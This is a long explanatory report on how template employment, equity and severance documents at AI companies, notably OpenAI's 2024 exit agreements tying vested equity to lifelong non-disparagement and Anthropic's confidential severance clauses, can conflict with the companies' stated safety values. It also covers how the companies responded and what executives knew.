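# How standard legal and HR documents can override an AI lab's stated safety values

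## The documents, who writes them, and how they can defeat a stated value

Companies that develop advanced AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish commitments to safety, candour and openness to criticism. Some appear in charters, mission statements and safety frameworks. Others are promises to staff, for instance that nobody will suffer for raising a concern. In this report, *stated values* means both a company's public commitments and those it makes to its own people.

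The same companies hire, pay and part with those people under contracts and policies. Lawyers and human-resources (HR) staff assemble much of this paperwork from *boilerplate*, standard wording copied from a template into many documents with little or no change. This wording can conflict with the companies' stated values. A document *overrides* a stated value when its terms require people to act against that value, pay them to do so, or frighten them into it. The best-known case came to light in May 2024. OpenAI was pressing departing staff to agree not to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned, as *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recounts.

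### From offer letter to departure

An engineer who joins an AI company in California first receives an offer letter, which sets out her job, salary and benefits. Cooley GO's *Drafting offer letters*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, advises employers to keep a few basic templates, often only two pages long, that cover nearly every hire. Typically a lawyer writes the template, HR fills in the blanks, and the engineer and a manager or officer sign it. The drafter's main concern is to avoid making a promise by accident. Most US employment is "at will", meaning that either side can end it at any time without giving a reason, and Cooley GO warns employers against even "soft statements" about "looking forward to a long relationship". Senior hires usually sign a longer employment contract instead. The law firm DLA Piper says such contracts are also more common outside the United States.

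The letter comes with a confidentiality agreement, and Cooley GO treats her signature on it as a condition of the job. A *confidentiality clause* is a promise not to reveal certain information, sometimes including the existence of the agreement itself. An invented one might read: "Employee will not disclose any non-public information about the Company, or the existence of this Agreement." The drafter wants to protect trade secrets, which at an AI company include training methods and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. But Hrdy and Seaman note in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* that confidentiality agreements almost always cover more than what the law counts as a trade secret. They also tend to be part of what the legal scholar Orly Lobel (2021) calls a "boilerplate bundle" of restrictions on what people may do and say after they leave. She cites research in which such bundling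 covered more than eighty percent of workers.

Part of the engineer's pay is equity, meaning shares or similar units in the company. A lawyer drafts the equity plan. Crowell & Moring's *Board, Officer, or Stockholder Approval* (2022) lists stock plans among the matters that need board approval, so the plan goes before the directors at least once. The engineer signs a grant agreement under the plan. DLA Piper's *Equity incentive plan basics* (2025) recommends fairly standard terms to new companies, partly to save legal fees and partly to reassure investors. On the usual schedule, she earns a year's worth of equity at the end of her first year, then a little every month until the end of the fourth. The equity she has earned by working for the agreed time is her *vested equity*.

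The drafter of an equity plan must satisfy tax and securities rules and also wants to keep strangers off the list of stockholders. Plans therefore restrict transfers, and some let the company buy back vested shares at fair market value when an employee leaves. A *clawback* is harsher because it lets the company take back pay or equity that it has already paid or the employee has already earned. An invented example is "If Employee breaches this Agreement, the Company may cancel Employee's vested units without payment." Holders of a private company's equity also have few chances to sell it. Many wait for a *tender offer*, an organised sale of equity for cash, and whoever decides who may take part has some power over them.

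Outsiders seldom see such terms. Anthropic's became public in October 2026, when it filed for a stock-market listing with 33 exhibits, including documents on equity plans and severance. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, highlights a rule that employees who join a competitor lose their shares of a new class of voting stock. The stock carries no economic rights, so they lose only their votes on limited matters.

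In her first week the engineer also receives a handbook of company policies. HR usually puts it together, with counsel supplying or checking the text. Cooley GO, in a guide last reviewed in 2014, suggests asking counsel for "off-the shelf" policies that a company can adopt in minutes. The guide recommends a policy against *retaliation*, which means punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissing, demoting or isolating them. The engineer signs a form to confirm she has read the handbook.

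Handbook drafters fear that a court will treat the handbook as a contract, so the Nonprofit Risk Management Center's *Creating an Effective Employee Handbook for Your Nonprofit* recommends a prominent disclaimer on the first page. An *at-will disclaimer* states that employment can end at any time and that policies create no contractual rights, for example, "Nothing in this handbook is a contract or limits the Company's right to end your employment." *Employee handbook receipt acknowledgment*, a sample form from SHRM, the main American body for HR professionals, goes further. It states that the manual supersedes earlier "oral or written representations" about the terms of employment, and that only the company's president, in writing, can agree to anything other than at-will employment. Read literally, that could cover a manager's spoken assurance to an employee.

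Some years later the company lets her go and gives her a separation agreement. It offers *severance*, which is money beyond what she has already earned. California does not require employers to pay it, according to the California Employment Law Report's *Termination and employment separation checklist for California employers* (2023). In return she signs a *release of claims*, giving up her right to sue. The agreement typically also includes a *non-disparagement clause*, a promise not to criticise the company: "Employee will not make any statement that could harm the Company's reputation." Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren't gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023) describes both terms as usual conditions of severance.

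A non-disparagement promise can cover true statements, while defamation law reaches only false statements of fact. Mintz's *Corporate Divorce Series* (2015), a law firm's advice column, recommends drafting the clause "generously to encompass facts and opinions". Unless the drafter adds an exception, it can cover even a fact that anyone could read in a newspaper.

A lawyer writing a separation agreement has a narrow goal. *Separation agreements*, Bernstein's practice note for employers' attorneys, describes it as a comprehensive and defensible release that lets the employer avoid litigation. Ready-made forms serve the same goal. Thomson Reuters' *Separation and Release of Claims Agreement (CA)* already includes confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, and its publisher describes it as "drafted in favor of the employer". Bernstein also tells lawyers to check the draft against the employer's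 other documents, but the contents he mentions are severance formulas, bonus payments and restrictive covenants. This check would probably catch a wrong payout more readily than a conflict with a published safety commitment.

These documents also need little formal approval. In Crowell & Moring's division of labour, officers handle ordinary contracts and lower-tier personnel decisions, often with no written approval or vote. An HR manager or an executive signs the engineer's agreement, and the board may never see the template.

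### What the clauses are for

This can all happen without bad faith. AI companies hold secrets that competitors and foreign governments want. Bullock and Arnold, who argue for stronger protection of AI whistleblowers, accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to a rival.

Releases of legal claims end disputes that would cost both sides more to fight than the claims are worth. One employment lawyer told SHRM that a lawsuit from someone in the mailroom can cost as much to defend as one from the chief executive. The employee gets cash and an end to the dispute. Keeping the amount confidential stops departing employees from using the previous person's package as the minimum in their own negotiations.

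Non-disparagement clauses address an imbalance between a dismissed employee, who can publish her version of events, and the company, which often cannot respond without exposing private personnel matters or inviting a new claim. Even a valid clause has limits. Mintz notes that the duty to testify truthfully overrides it, and according to SHRM, no release can stop an employee from filing a charge with the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination.

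This defence is strongest where the employee can refuse and lose only a few weeks' or months' extra pay. It is much weaker when refusing puts at risk something she has already earned. It also assumes an ordinary employer, whose former staff mostly have grievances about managers and pay. At an AI company, the same sentence can cover an engineer's opinion that a safety test was inadequate, the sort of criticism the company may have told the public it welcomes.

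### Three ways of overriding a value

Unlike a signed contract, a company's stated value is usually not legally binding. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that in a 2017 case over Hewlett-Packard's code of conduct, a US appeals court called such a code "inherently aspirational". The ruling concerned securities fraud, so it does not settle what a code means between a company and its staff, but it suggests how little weight a court may give one. Whether OpenAI's founding mission bound its leaders is still undecided. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a jury sidestepped the question in May 2026 by finding that Elon Musk had sued over it too late.

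A company can choose to give a value legal force. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the public benefit purpose in its certificate of incorporation, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The company must balance this purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people it materially affects. A company-wide duty to balance interests is very different from a right that one engineer could use against a clause she has signed. In one example of a legal override, Google DeepMind staff have challenged a lifelong non-disparagement clause that they fear could silence warnings about AI risks, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

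A document can allow people to speak but make them lose money if they do. OpenAI's exit papers did this by tying vested equity to a promise of silence. Ordinary severance puts milder pressure on departing employees, who can stay free to speak by turning down money they had not already earned. The distinction between earned and unearned money has some legal basis. SHRM notes that California employers may not make people give up wages, bonuses or overtime they have earned in order to get a release signed. Pay can also work against a stated safety value without any clause about speech, if bonuses reward a fast launch and nothing rewards a delay for safety.

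People obey clauses that no court would uphold. Sullivan, in *The Puzzling Persistence of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, gives the obvious reason why employers keep such terms: workers don't know that the terms are invalid, or won't risk the cost of proving it. The result is a *chilling effect*, in which people stay silent because they fear a penalty, whether or not anyone could lawfully impose it. Bullock and Arnold make the same point about AI companies, where the threat of a suit might deter a whistleblower even if the suit would fail. An engineer might also withhold information from an outside safety reviewer because she worries about breaching her confidentiality agreement, a risk that *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) raises.

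One clause can defeat a stated value in all these ways at once, but they need different fixes. Deleting a clause from the template doesn't help people who signed the old version, and a company's private decision never to enforce a term doesn't remove people's fear of it.

### What the leaders knew

When a document turns out to conflict with a company's stated values, executives often say they didn't know. Sometimes this is true, because a chief executive may never have seen a separation template that HR took from a law firm years earlier. The company then lacks someone who knows both the template's wording and the company's promises. A *document audit* gives someone that knowledge through a systematic check of an organisation's templates and signed agreements against the law, its policies and its stated values.

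Other leaders have signed the relevant page without taking it in, as busy people do when counsel gives them a stack of papers to sign. Another approval step would only add another signature from someone who hadn't read the document. Giving signers a short, plain summary of what the terms let the company do to a former employee who criticises it might help more.

Some leaders knew the wording and approved it. They learn nothing from an audit, so change has to come from someone able to overrule or penalise them, such as independent directors, a regulator, a court, or staff who refuse to sign. Sullivan allows that mistake explains some unenforceable terms but finds that sophisticated parties often use them knowingly, which is a reason not to assume innocence too quickly.

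Outsiders have trouble telling these cases apart, because a signature proves only that the signer had the chance to read the document. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he "did not know this was happening", and Quartz then reported on leaked documents with his signature. Todor Markov, a former researcher, later declared in a court filing covered by Fortune (2025) that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Even an executive who was unaware of a clause at first can't claim to be unaware of it after a departing employee has objected to it and the executive has decided to keep it.

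Openly negotiated deals, such as military and government contracts, are a different problem. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement from 2021, Google and Amazon Web Services supply cloud computing to Israel. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that neither company may shut the service down or deny it to particular government bodies. If such terms clash with a company's principles, its leaders have either weighed the principle and put something else first, or they read it differently from their critics. Checking templates won't resolve that. Sofia Liguori, the Google DeepMind engineer whom Breese profiles, confronted both problems. She objected to Nimbus, and her campaign also helped force a retreat on the gagging of former staff.

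## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Many people who left OpenAI saw the full terms of their exit only as they were leaving. Once they had signed, they could not warn colleagues who would later get the same papers. The public learned of the terms on 17 May 2024, when the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). The article reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, and that even acknowledging the agreement breached it. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the promise after signing, could lose all their vested equity. Five days later, Vox ran a second story based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and published the most important of them.

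### How the papers fitted together

OpenAI was then a private company valued at about $80 billion, and its staff often received most of their expected pay as equity. The equity came in units that holders could sell only when OpenAI organised a tender offer. Business Insider explains that people who join start-ups on such terms accept a relatively low salary at first for the chance of a large gain years later.

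The threat began in the founding documents of a holding company that handled OpenAI's equity, under which former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. Other clauses allowed OpenAI to reduce the vested holding of anyone it had dismissed to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and gave it absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. New employees accepted the 60-day condition in their joining paperwork, and few gave it much thought. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims, so even employees who noticed the condition had little reason to expect a ban on criticism.

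Departing OpenAI employees received a separation letter signed by Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, its vice-president of people. In it, OpenAI told people with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement" and had 60 days to do so "in order to retain such Units". The threat to their equity was clear, but that sentence did not mention that the release included a promise to stay silent.

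The non-disparagement promise was in the general release itself, which OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, collects the main passages. The departing employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and agreed "now and forever" to keep the agreement's terms confidential. Breaking either promise carried uncapped "liability for all damages OpenAI might incur".

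The clause covered derogatory statements, which can be true, so it reached well beyond defamation. The wording about harming OpenAI's reputation narrowed it slightly, because a signer could argue that a careful technical criticism was not "calculated" to do harm. But most criticism of a company's safety work will hurt its reputation if people believe it.

Another disputed passage was a promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with suppliers, investors and others. The post interpreted it as covering almost anything that might hurt the business, including its valuation. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under one of these agreements, thought it was meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. His reading fits the usual purpose of such clauses better, and the post's writers, who are not lawyers, acknowledged that he might be right. But a former employee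 deciding whether to publish a critical evaluation of an OpenAI model would have to consider the broader reading too, because she would have to pay a lawyer to argue against it.

The release also had a weakness as a contract. A contract normally needs *consideration*, meaning that each side gives the other something of value. Ordinary severance agreements meet that test by offering new money, but according to Vox, OpenAI's release offered only equity that the employee had already vested. She could have argued that she was getting nothing for her silence. OpenAI could have answered that the founding papers had always made her units conditional. This argument is stronger for the waiver of claims, which the founding papers mentioned, than for the lifelong silence, which OpenAI's own form introduced. In theory, a departing employee could have had her own lawyer write a plain waiver of claims,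 submitted it within the 60 days and stayed free to speak, though it is unknown whether OpenAI would have accepted it.

OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise silence before 2019, when the threat to their equity began. One person who worked there in 2017, when it was still only a nonprofit, recalls in the discussion under the post that his exit agreement contained a non-disparagement clause but no threat, because he had no equity to lose. The combination may therefore have been unplanned. A lawyer may have written a routine release requirement into the new equity papers while HR kept using an exit form that already had a non-disparagement clause. Some of the wording looks like boilerplate. The secrecy clause covers a "monetary settlement amount", although the signer was getting no new money, and the list of protected relationships includes "portfolio companies", a phrase one would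 expect in an investment firm's paperwork. None of this proves where the text came from, and a drafting accident cannot explain what OpenAI's staff wrote to people who hesitated to sign.

### Seven days to sign

The founding papers and the separation letter allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee asked for two more weeks. The representative warned by email that not signing "could impact your equity", said this was true for everyone, and added that "we're just doing things by the book".

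The 60-day condition does not explain the one-week deadline, which left very little time to find an employment lawyer and have her read a long release, a separation letter and the papers of an unusual holding company. The short deadline also made people less likely to notice how much further the release went than the condition required. Vox asked four employment and labour law specialists whether OpenAI's conduct was "by the book". One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Vox reported that most former employees gave in.

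One departing employee turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer. In its next set of documents, OpenAI changed the threat, warning that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale the company might arrange. He would keep his units but might never be able to turn them into cash. This threat relied on the company's discretion over tender offers, so OpenAI no longer had to defend a power to cancel vested equity.

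Vox asked whether OpenAI had ever excluded anyone from a sale in this way or planned to. A spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. This would reassure former employees who had joined a competitor, but its meaning for those who had refused to sign is less clear. Vox could not establish who had authorised the warning.

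### What it costs to refuse

A threat of this kind can work even if the company never carries it out. Take an engineer who leaves with $2 million in vested units. She thinks it very unlikely that OpenAI would cancel them and puts the chance at 5%. Her expected loss from refusing to sign is the probability multiplied by the amount at stake:

0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000.

Now suppose her lawyer convinces her that cancellation would never survive in court, and the company warns her about tender offers instead. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it will keep her out of them, and she reckons that units she cannot sell that way are worth half as much. Her expected loss is now

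0.20 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $200,000.

The second threat is milder, but its expected cost to the departing employee is twice as high because she thinks the company is more likely to carry it out. The company could also do so and still accurately say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

These figures apply if she is indifferent to risk, but few people are when most of their wealth is at stake. Suppose she has another $500,000 in savings and her well-being rises with the logarithm of her wealth. Economists often assume this logarithmic relationship, under which losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. A 5% risk of falling from $2.5 million to $500,000 is then as bad for her as a certain loss of about $193,000, and the 20% risk of a sales ban is as bad as a certain loss of about $243,000.

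By refusing to sign, she would take that risk but keep her freedom to criticise OpenAI. Her criticism would mostly benefit other people, such as the public, regulators and colleagues still at the company, while she alone would bear the cost. She could therefore reasonably sign even if she thought her criticism would be worth far more to the world than $200,000.

Her probabilities are guesses, and the company could influence them. Altman and OpenAI later said that the company had never cancelled vested units, even for people who did not sign. If that is right, the true chance of cancellation may have been close to zero. But departing staff had no way of knowing this. People who had already signed could not discuss the terms, and OpenAI's representatives told departing staff that refusing could affect their equity.

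Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement. He decided before OpenAI had given any public assurance about vested equity, so he had to take the threat to his units seriously. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to speak under his own name. In June 2024 he joined a group of current and former OpenAI staff who went to the New York Times, and he told the paper that the company was "recklessly racing" to be first to artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any job a person can. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that the group also complained about the exit agreements.

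The LessWrong post lists three other former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, who were not bound by the agreement because they had refused it or had never received it.

### Who knew

Altman apologised on X the day after the first story. He wrote that the company had never clawed back vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He said he had not known about it but should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Kwon said that the provision had been there since 2019 and that "the team did catch this" about a month before. He took the blame for the delay. Together, the two statements describe an old mistake that OpenAI found by itself shortly before a reporter did.

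The documents make that account harder to accept. Kwon signed the separation letter that contains the 60-day condition. Altman signed the holding company's founding papers as chief executive on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page are his. If Kwon was right that the provision dated from 2019, someone kept it or copied it in papers that Altman signed four years later. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem, which did not answer the question.

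Gizmodo reported that the documents "suggest Altman did know". The evidence isn't quite that strong, since a holding company's founding papers are the kind of document a chief executive might sign without reading. Altman may also have had less reason than his employees to study the units' terms. He has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

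When Altman wrote "i did not know this was happening", "this" could refer to the clause in the founding papers, to the exit letters, or to the emails in which company representatives pressed people to sign. His signature on the founding papers is good evidence that he had them in front of him, but little evidence of whether he knew what departing staff were receiving a year later. He is still responsible for the papers, because a signer generally answers for a document whether or not he has read it. OpenAI expected departing staff to accept the same rule after having a week to review their own papers.

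Kwon's position is harder to defend because the condition in his letter was a single plain sentence. HR could conceivably have added his signature to a template automatically, so that he seldom looked at the letters, but he has not publicly said so.

The change of threat is stronger evidence than either signature of what people at OpenAI knew. After a former employee objected through a lawyer, someone at OpenAI dropped the reference to cancellation and wrote a new warning based on a different power in the founding papers. Whoever did this understood that the company was using equity to get signatures, but it is unknown how far up the company that understanding went. The timing is also unclear, because Vox dates one of the seven-day emails to the spring of 2024, which could be shortly before or after the "catch" that Kwon described.

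Todor Markov made the most direct accusation, that Altman lied to staff about what he knew. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Markov made it in April 2025, in support of a brief that he and eleven other former employees asked to file in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation. Markov was by then working at Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

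Markov's evidence is strongest on what Altman told his staff. At a company-wide meeting, Altman denied knowing about the clause, according to Futurism, and Vox published the documents with his signature soon afterwards. Markov seems to have inferred what Altman actually knew from the same documents as everyone else. He also concluded that OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to put safety ahead of a race, had been a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic recruits. The exit papers alone can't support that conclusion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the brief, saying that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues.

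Musk's case went to trial in 2026, and on 12 May his lawyer, Steven Molo, cross-examined Altman at length about his honesty. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said, "I think so." Molo then named four witnesses who had testified that Altman had lied to or misled them: former OpenAI executives Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, and former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman disagreed with them. Molo also questioned him about his business interests, his 2023 Senate testimony and his dismissal by OpenAI's board that year. The Mendocino Voice's detailed account of the day (2026) does not mention the exit papers.

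The other witnesses' testimony may affect how far one trusts Altman's word in general, but neither it nor the verdict is evidence of what he read in April 2023. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the verdict was based on the timing of Musk's suit, and Musk said he would appeal.

### The reversal and the release letters

OpenAI backed down in stages over less than a week. In his post of 18 May, Altman promised that vested equity was safe whether or not people signed the exit papers, and said the company was already changing them. He also invited former employees worried about an agreement they had signed to contact him, and said the company would fix that too. Critics thought this did too little for former employees. On 22 May OpenAI told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, release former employees from their existing non-disparagement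 promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and notify them. The company said the old wording "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be".

OpenAI thereby conceded that its paperwork had contradicted its values, but its statement did not cover tender offers. Piper called on the company to promise that it would never exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising it. Former employees she spoke to were nervous because the founding papers gave OpenAI so many ways to retaliate that giving up one of them offered limited reassurance. If the engineer with $2 million in units now puts the chance of a sales ban at 5% instead of 20%, her expected loss from angering the company falls from $200,000 to $50,000, which is still a lot to risk by publishing a blog post.

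Former employees compared their release letters in the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, and the wording differed. In one version OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". That covered the whole document, including the promise of secrecy, but OpenAI could change its intention. In another version the company released the recipient from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision", which was firmer but left the rest of the agreement in force. One recipient pointed out that the original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both parties, and that the legal status of an email from only one of them was uncertain. A court might well hold OpenAI to its assurance if a former employee had relied on it, but she would have to go to court to find out.

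The narrower letter lifted OpenAI's ban on criticism but not the ban on disclosing that the first ban had existed. The former employee from the nonprofit period wanted to announce that OpenAI had released him, then realised that the announcement would itself be a prohibited disclosure. He said nothing in public and wrote to HR to ask for permission, which he got. He wondered whether others were keeping quiet for the same reason and allowed that he might have been unusually cautious, but he was reading the document correctly.

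The post tried to get around this problem by borrowing the idea of the *warrant canary*. Some companies publish a statement that they have never received a secret government order for their customers' data, and take it down if one arrives, so that readers can infer what happened without anyone breaking the law. The post asked former OpenAI staff who were free of the agreement to say so publicly. The more people did, the more noticeable the silence of the others would be. One reader objected that a private contract, unlike a government order, might be able to compel people to speak falsely, so a company could draft its next agreement to defeat the scheme. The same reader doubted that OpenAI could successfully sue someone merely for staying silent.

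The authors counted more than 500 former employees who might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported a release. The true number of signers could be higher or lower than 500, because the list of former staff was incomplete and nobody knows how many of the people on it signed. Their list of people in influential safety and policy jobs, including some at the US and British governments' AI safety institutes, needed corrections. Three people wrote in to say they had never signed, and another said OpenAI had recently released her. Such mistakes would have been hard to avoid, since the agreement barred the people with accurate information from sharing it.

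Piper said that OpenAI had released far more people than the count suggested. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the reversal all later told her they had been released, as did many others. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. Those who had signed earlier did not reliably receive it but could get a release by writing to HR. Her sources were people willing to talk to a journalist, so they were not a random sample. Still, she argued that releasing only some people after promising to release nearly all would have been hard to hide and of little use to OpenAI. Hilton thought that most of those who kept quiet did not want to attach their names to a controversy or had never planned to criticise the company. Piper's reports from former employees are better evidence than the silence of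 others, and OpenAI probably did release most signers.

The exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI also promised not to disparage the employee, is more troubling than its size suggests. Piper said it covered Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. Hilton guessed that it covered only the original Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of other senior people. A mutual promise is fairer than the standard form because both sides get something. But senior people are the most likely to know how OpenAI made its decisions about safety, and if these guesses are right, some of them now run one of its main competitors. OpenAI could have released them from their side of the promise while keeping its own, but it chose not to.

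### Signers who said the clause did not stop them

Some people who signed did not think the non-disparagement promise had silenced them. One, who had gone on to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, was apparently Beth Barnes, its head of research. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists Barnes as recently released from the promise. She had assumed that OpenAI could not sue her for saying something true and reasonable, because the idea seemed absurd, and later legal advice suggested that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. OpenAI had refused to let her donate her equity, but it had never occurred to her that the company might claw it back or stop her selling it, and by 2024 she had sold all of it. As far as she could remember, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She thought signing had probably still had some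 effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her word and can be trusted with confidential information.

She still believed that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies outside a small circle, but she attributed this mainly to other pressures. Confidentiality agreements already covered anything a person had seen inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. Companies could also make a critic's life difficult informally, by being less willing to collaborate on research, enforcing confidentiality more strictly, or firing the critic's friends and colleagues. Many researchers also preferred to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

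Her point about confidentiality limits how much effect the non-disparagement clause can have had, at least on people whose criticisms drew on inside knowledge. It is less persuasive for people in jobs like hers, who evaluate AI models and form opinions about released products, often from public information or their own tests. The clause covered such opinions when they were derogatory. Hilton doubted that many of the policy and safety people on the list had felt constrained in their official work, which seldom involves openly disparaging a company. He also thought that some signers might never have noticed the clause.

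Other readers answered that this missed the point, because an official who has secretly promised not to disparage a company can't give the public reason to trust her praise of it, even if the promise has never influenced her. One reader proposed a stricter test for calling silence a breach of trust. It would require that someone in a position of trust had said something bland about OpenAI and was later proved to have known something damaging that ordinary confidentiality would have let her reveal. Nobody in the discussion produced such a case, though outsiders would have had great difficulty finding one while the secrecy clause was in force.

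The signer from METR wanted companies to drop non-disparagement clauses and to protect employees who report safety concerns, even when that means disclosing confidential information. She also liked a proposal for companies to mark certain public promises, such as pausing development at a given level of capability, and let employees anonymously attach corrections. The company would have to display the corrections next to the promise. OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns, and whistleblowers reported its agreements to the US securities regulator. The May 2024 reversal dealt with equity and disparagement but didn't change the confidentiality agreements, which she had put first among the reasons for silence.

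## Anthropic's severance agreements and the persistence of template wording

About six weeks after OpenAI dropped its exit terms, Anthropic had to respond to questions about its own. Around the start of July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a "significant financial incentive" to promise never to disparage the company or tell anyone about the promise. He based this on private information that he could not share. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

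Two current employees replied that they had signed nothing of the kind. This was weak evidence, because OpenAI's current staff had not seen their exit papers either. A former employee who left in June 2023 gave stronger evidence. He said Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement, so the practice did not apply to everyone who left.

Within days Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder then in charge of implementing its safety policy, replied from a new account. Another cofounder, Jack Clark, confirmed on X that the reply was the company's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included standard non-disparagement terms in severance agreements by default and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had since recognised that this routine use, "even in these narrow cases, conflicts with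 our mission", and had been reviewing its standard agreements since 1 June to remove the terms. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised concerns about safety at the company.

If the date is right, the review began a month before anyone publicly accused Anthropic, but only two weeks after Vox's first story about OpenAI. One reader asked why the company had said nothing until Habryka forced it to. A month is not long for legal work, and a company might reasonably want to finish redrafting before announcing anything. But an unannounced review did not help people who had already signed, since they still believed they could not speak.

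Habryka also objected to calling a clause "narrow" when Anthropic included it in severance agreements by default. Another reader answered that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off, which would explain why the man who left in 2023 received no offer. The foreign employment contracts may have mattered more, because refusing one means losing the job rather than just a severance payment. Habryka said it would be very weird to put such a clause in the papers people sign on joining, and that not even OpenAI had done so. McCandlish said Anthropic had done it in some countries, but he did not say which ones or how many people had signed.

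### The dispute over "unclear"

McCandlish added Anthropic regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear" about whether people could disclose the clause. Habryka called this a "straightforward lie" and said the agreements he had seen plainly forbade disclosure.

Neel Nanda, a former employee, quoted from his separation agreement in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts on LessWrong. He wrote that he had worked at Anthropic for six months, left in mid-2022 and received a cash payment under the agreement. He and the company each promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark about the other party". They also agreed to keep confidential "the terms and existence of this agreement" and the circumstances in which his work had ended. The non-disparagement clause had exceptions for reporting crimes and regulatory breaches, and for protected disclosures, a kind of whistleblowing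 that British employment law shields from retaliation. These exceptions probably would not have covered a blog post arguing that Anthropic was moving too fast.

The word "existence" is clear. Nanda allowed that McCandlish might not have known about Nanda's agreement. Nanda had no clear evidence that anyone else had signed similar terms, but he did not think he was the person Habryka had in mind. If Habryka meant someone else, Anthropic had offered such terms to at least two people.

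McCandlish then clarified that the company was "not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". He said he meant that everyone was now free to talk, whatever they had signed. Habryka pressed him to confirm outright that Anthropic had used such agreements, but McCandlish never confirmed it more directly than that.

McCandlish's first statement may have been true of some agreements, but it was a misleading answer to Habryka, who had alleged explicit secrecy terms. At least one former employee had signed an agreement containing them. McCandlish, a cofounder, could have made the mistake honestly if he was relying on a summary from HR or lawyers. Still, he was answering a public accusation about contract wording, so he or someone helping him should have read the contracts first.

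The offer not to enforce the non-disparagement clause over safety concerns also left it formally in force for other criticism. When Nanda asked to be released, Anthropic freed him from both the clause and the secrecy requirement. He encouraged others to write to HR and the legal team, though he could not promise them the same result.

Once free to speak, he criticized Anthropic only mildly. He was broadly a fan of the company and had recommended that friends take safety jobs there. His main criticism was that it might be too willing to advance AI capabilities and intensify the race between developers, and that it had not explained its position clearly in public. He might well call that a safety concern, while a company lawyer could call it a complaint about business strategy. His full release allowed him to make the criticism in either case.

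McCandlish said Anthropic would keep honouring its own side of any mutual agreements. OpenAI had treated mutual promises as a reason to keep former staff bound. Anthropic released Nanda from a mutual promise and, on McCandlish's account, stayed bound itself.

### The price of refusing

McCandlish's strongest point was about equity. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had threatened vested equity that was often worth millions of dollars. Nanda had no equity for Anthropic to threaten, and he saw nothing underhanded in how the company handled his pay.

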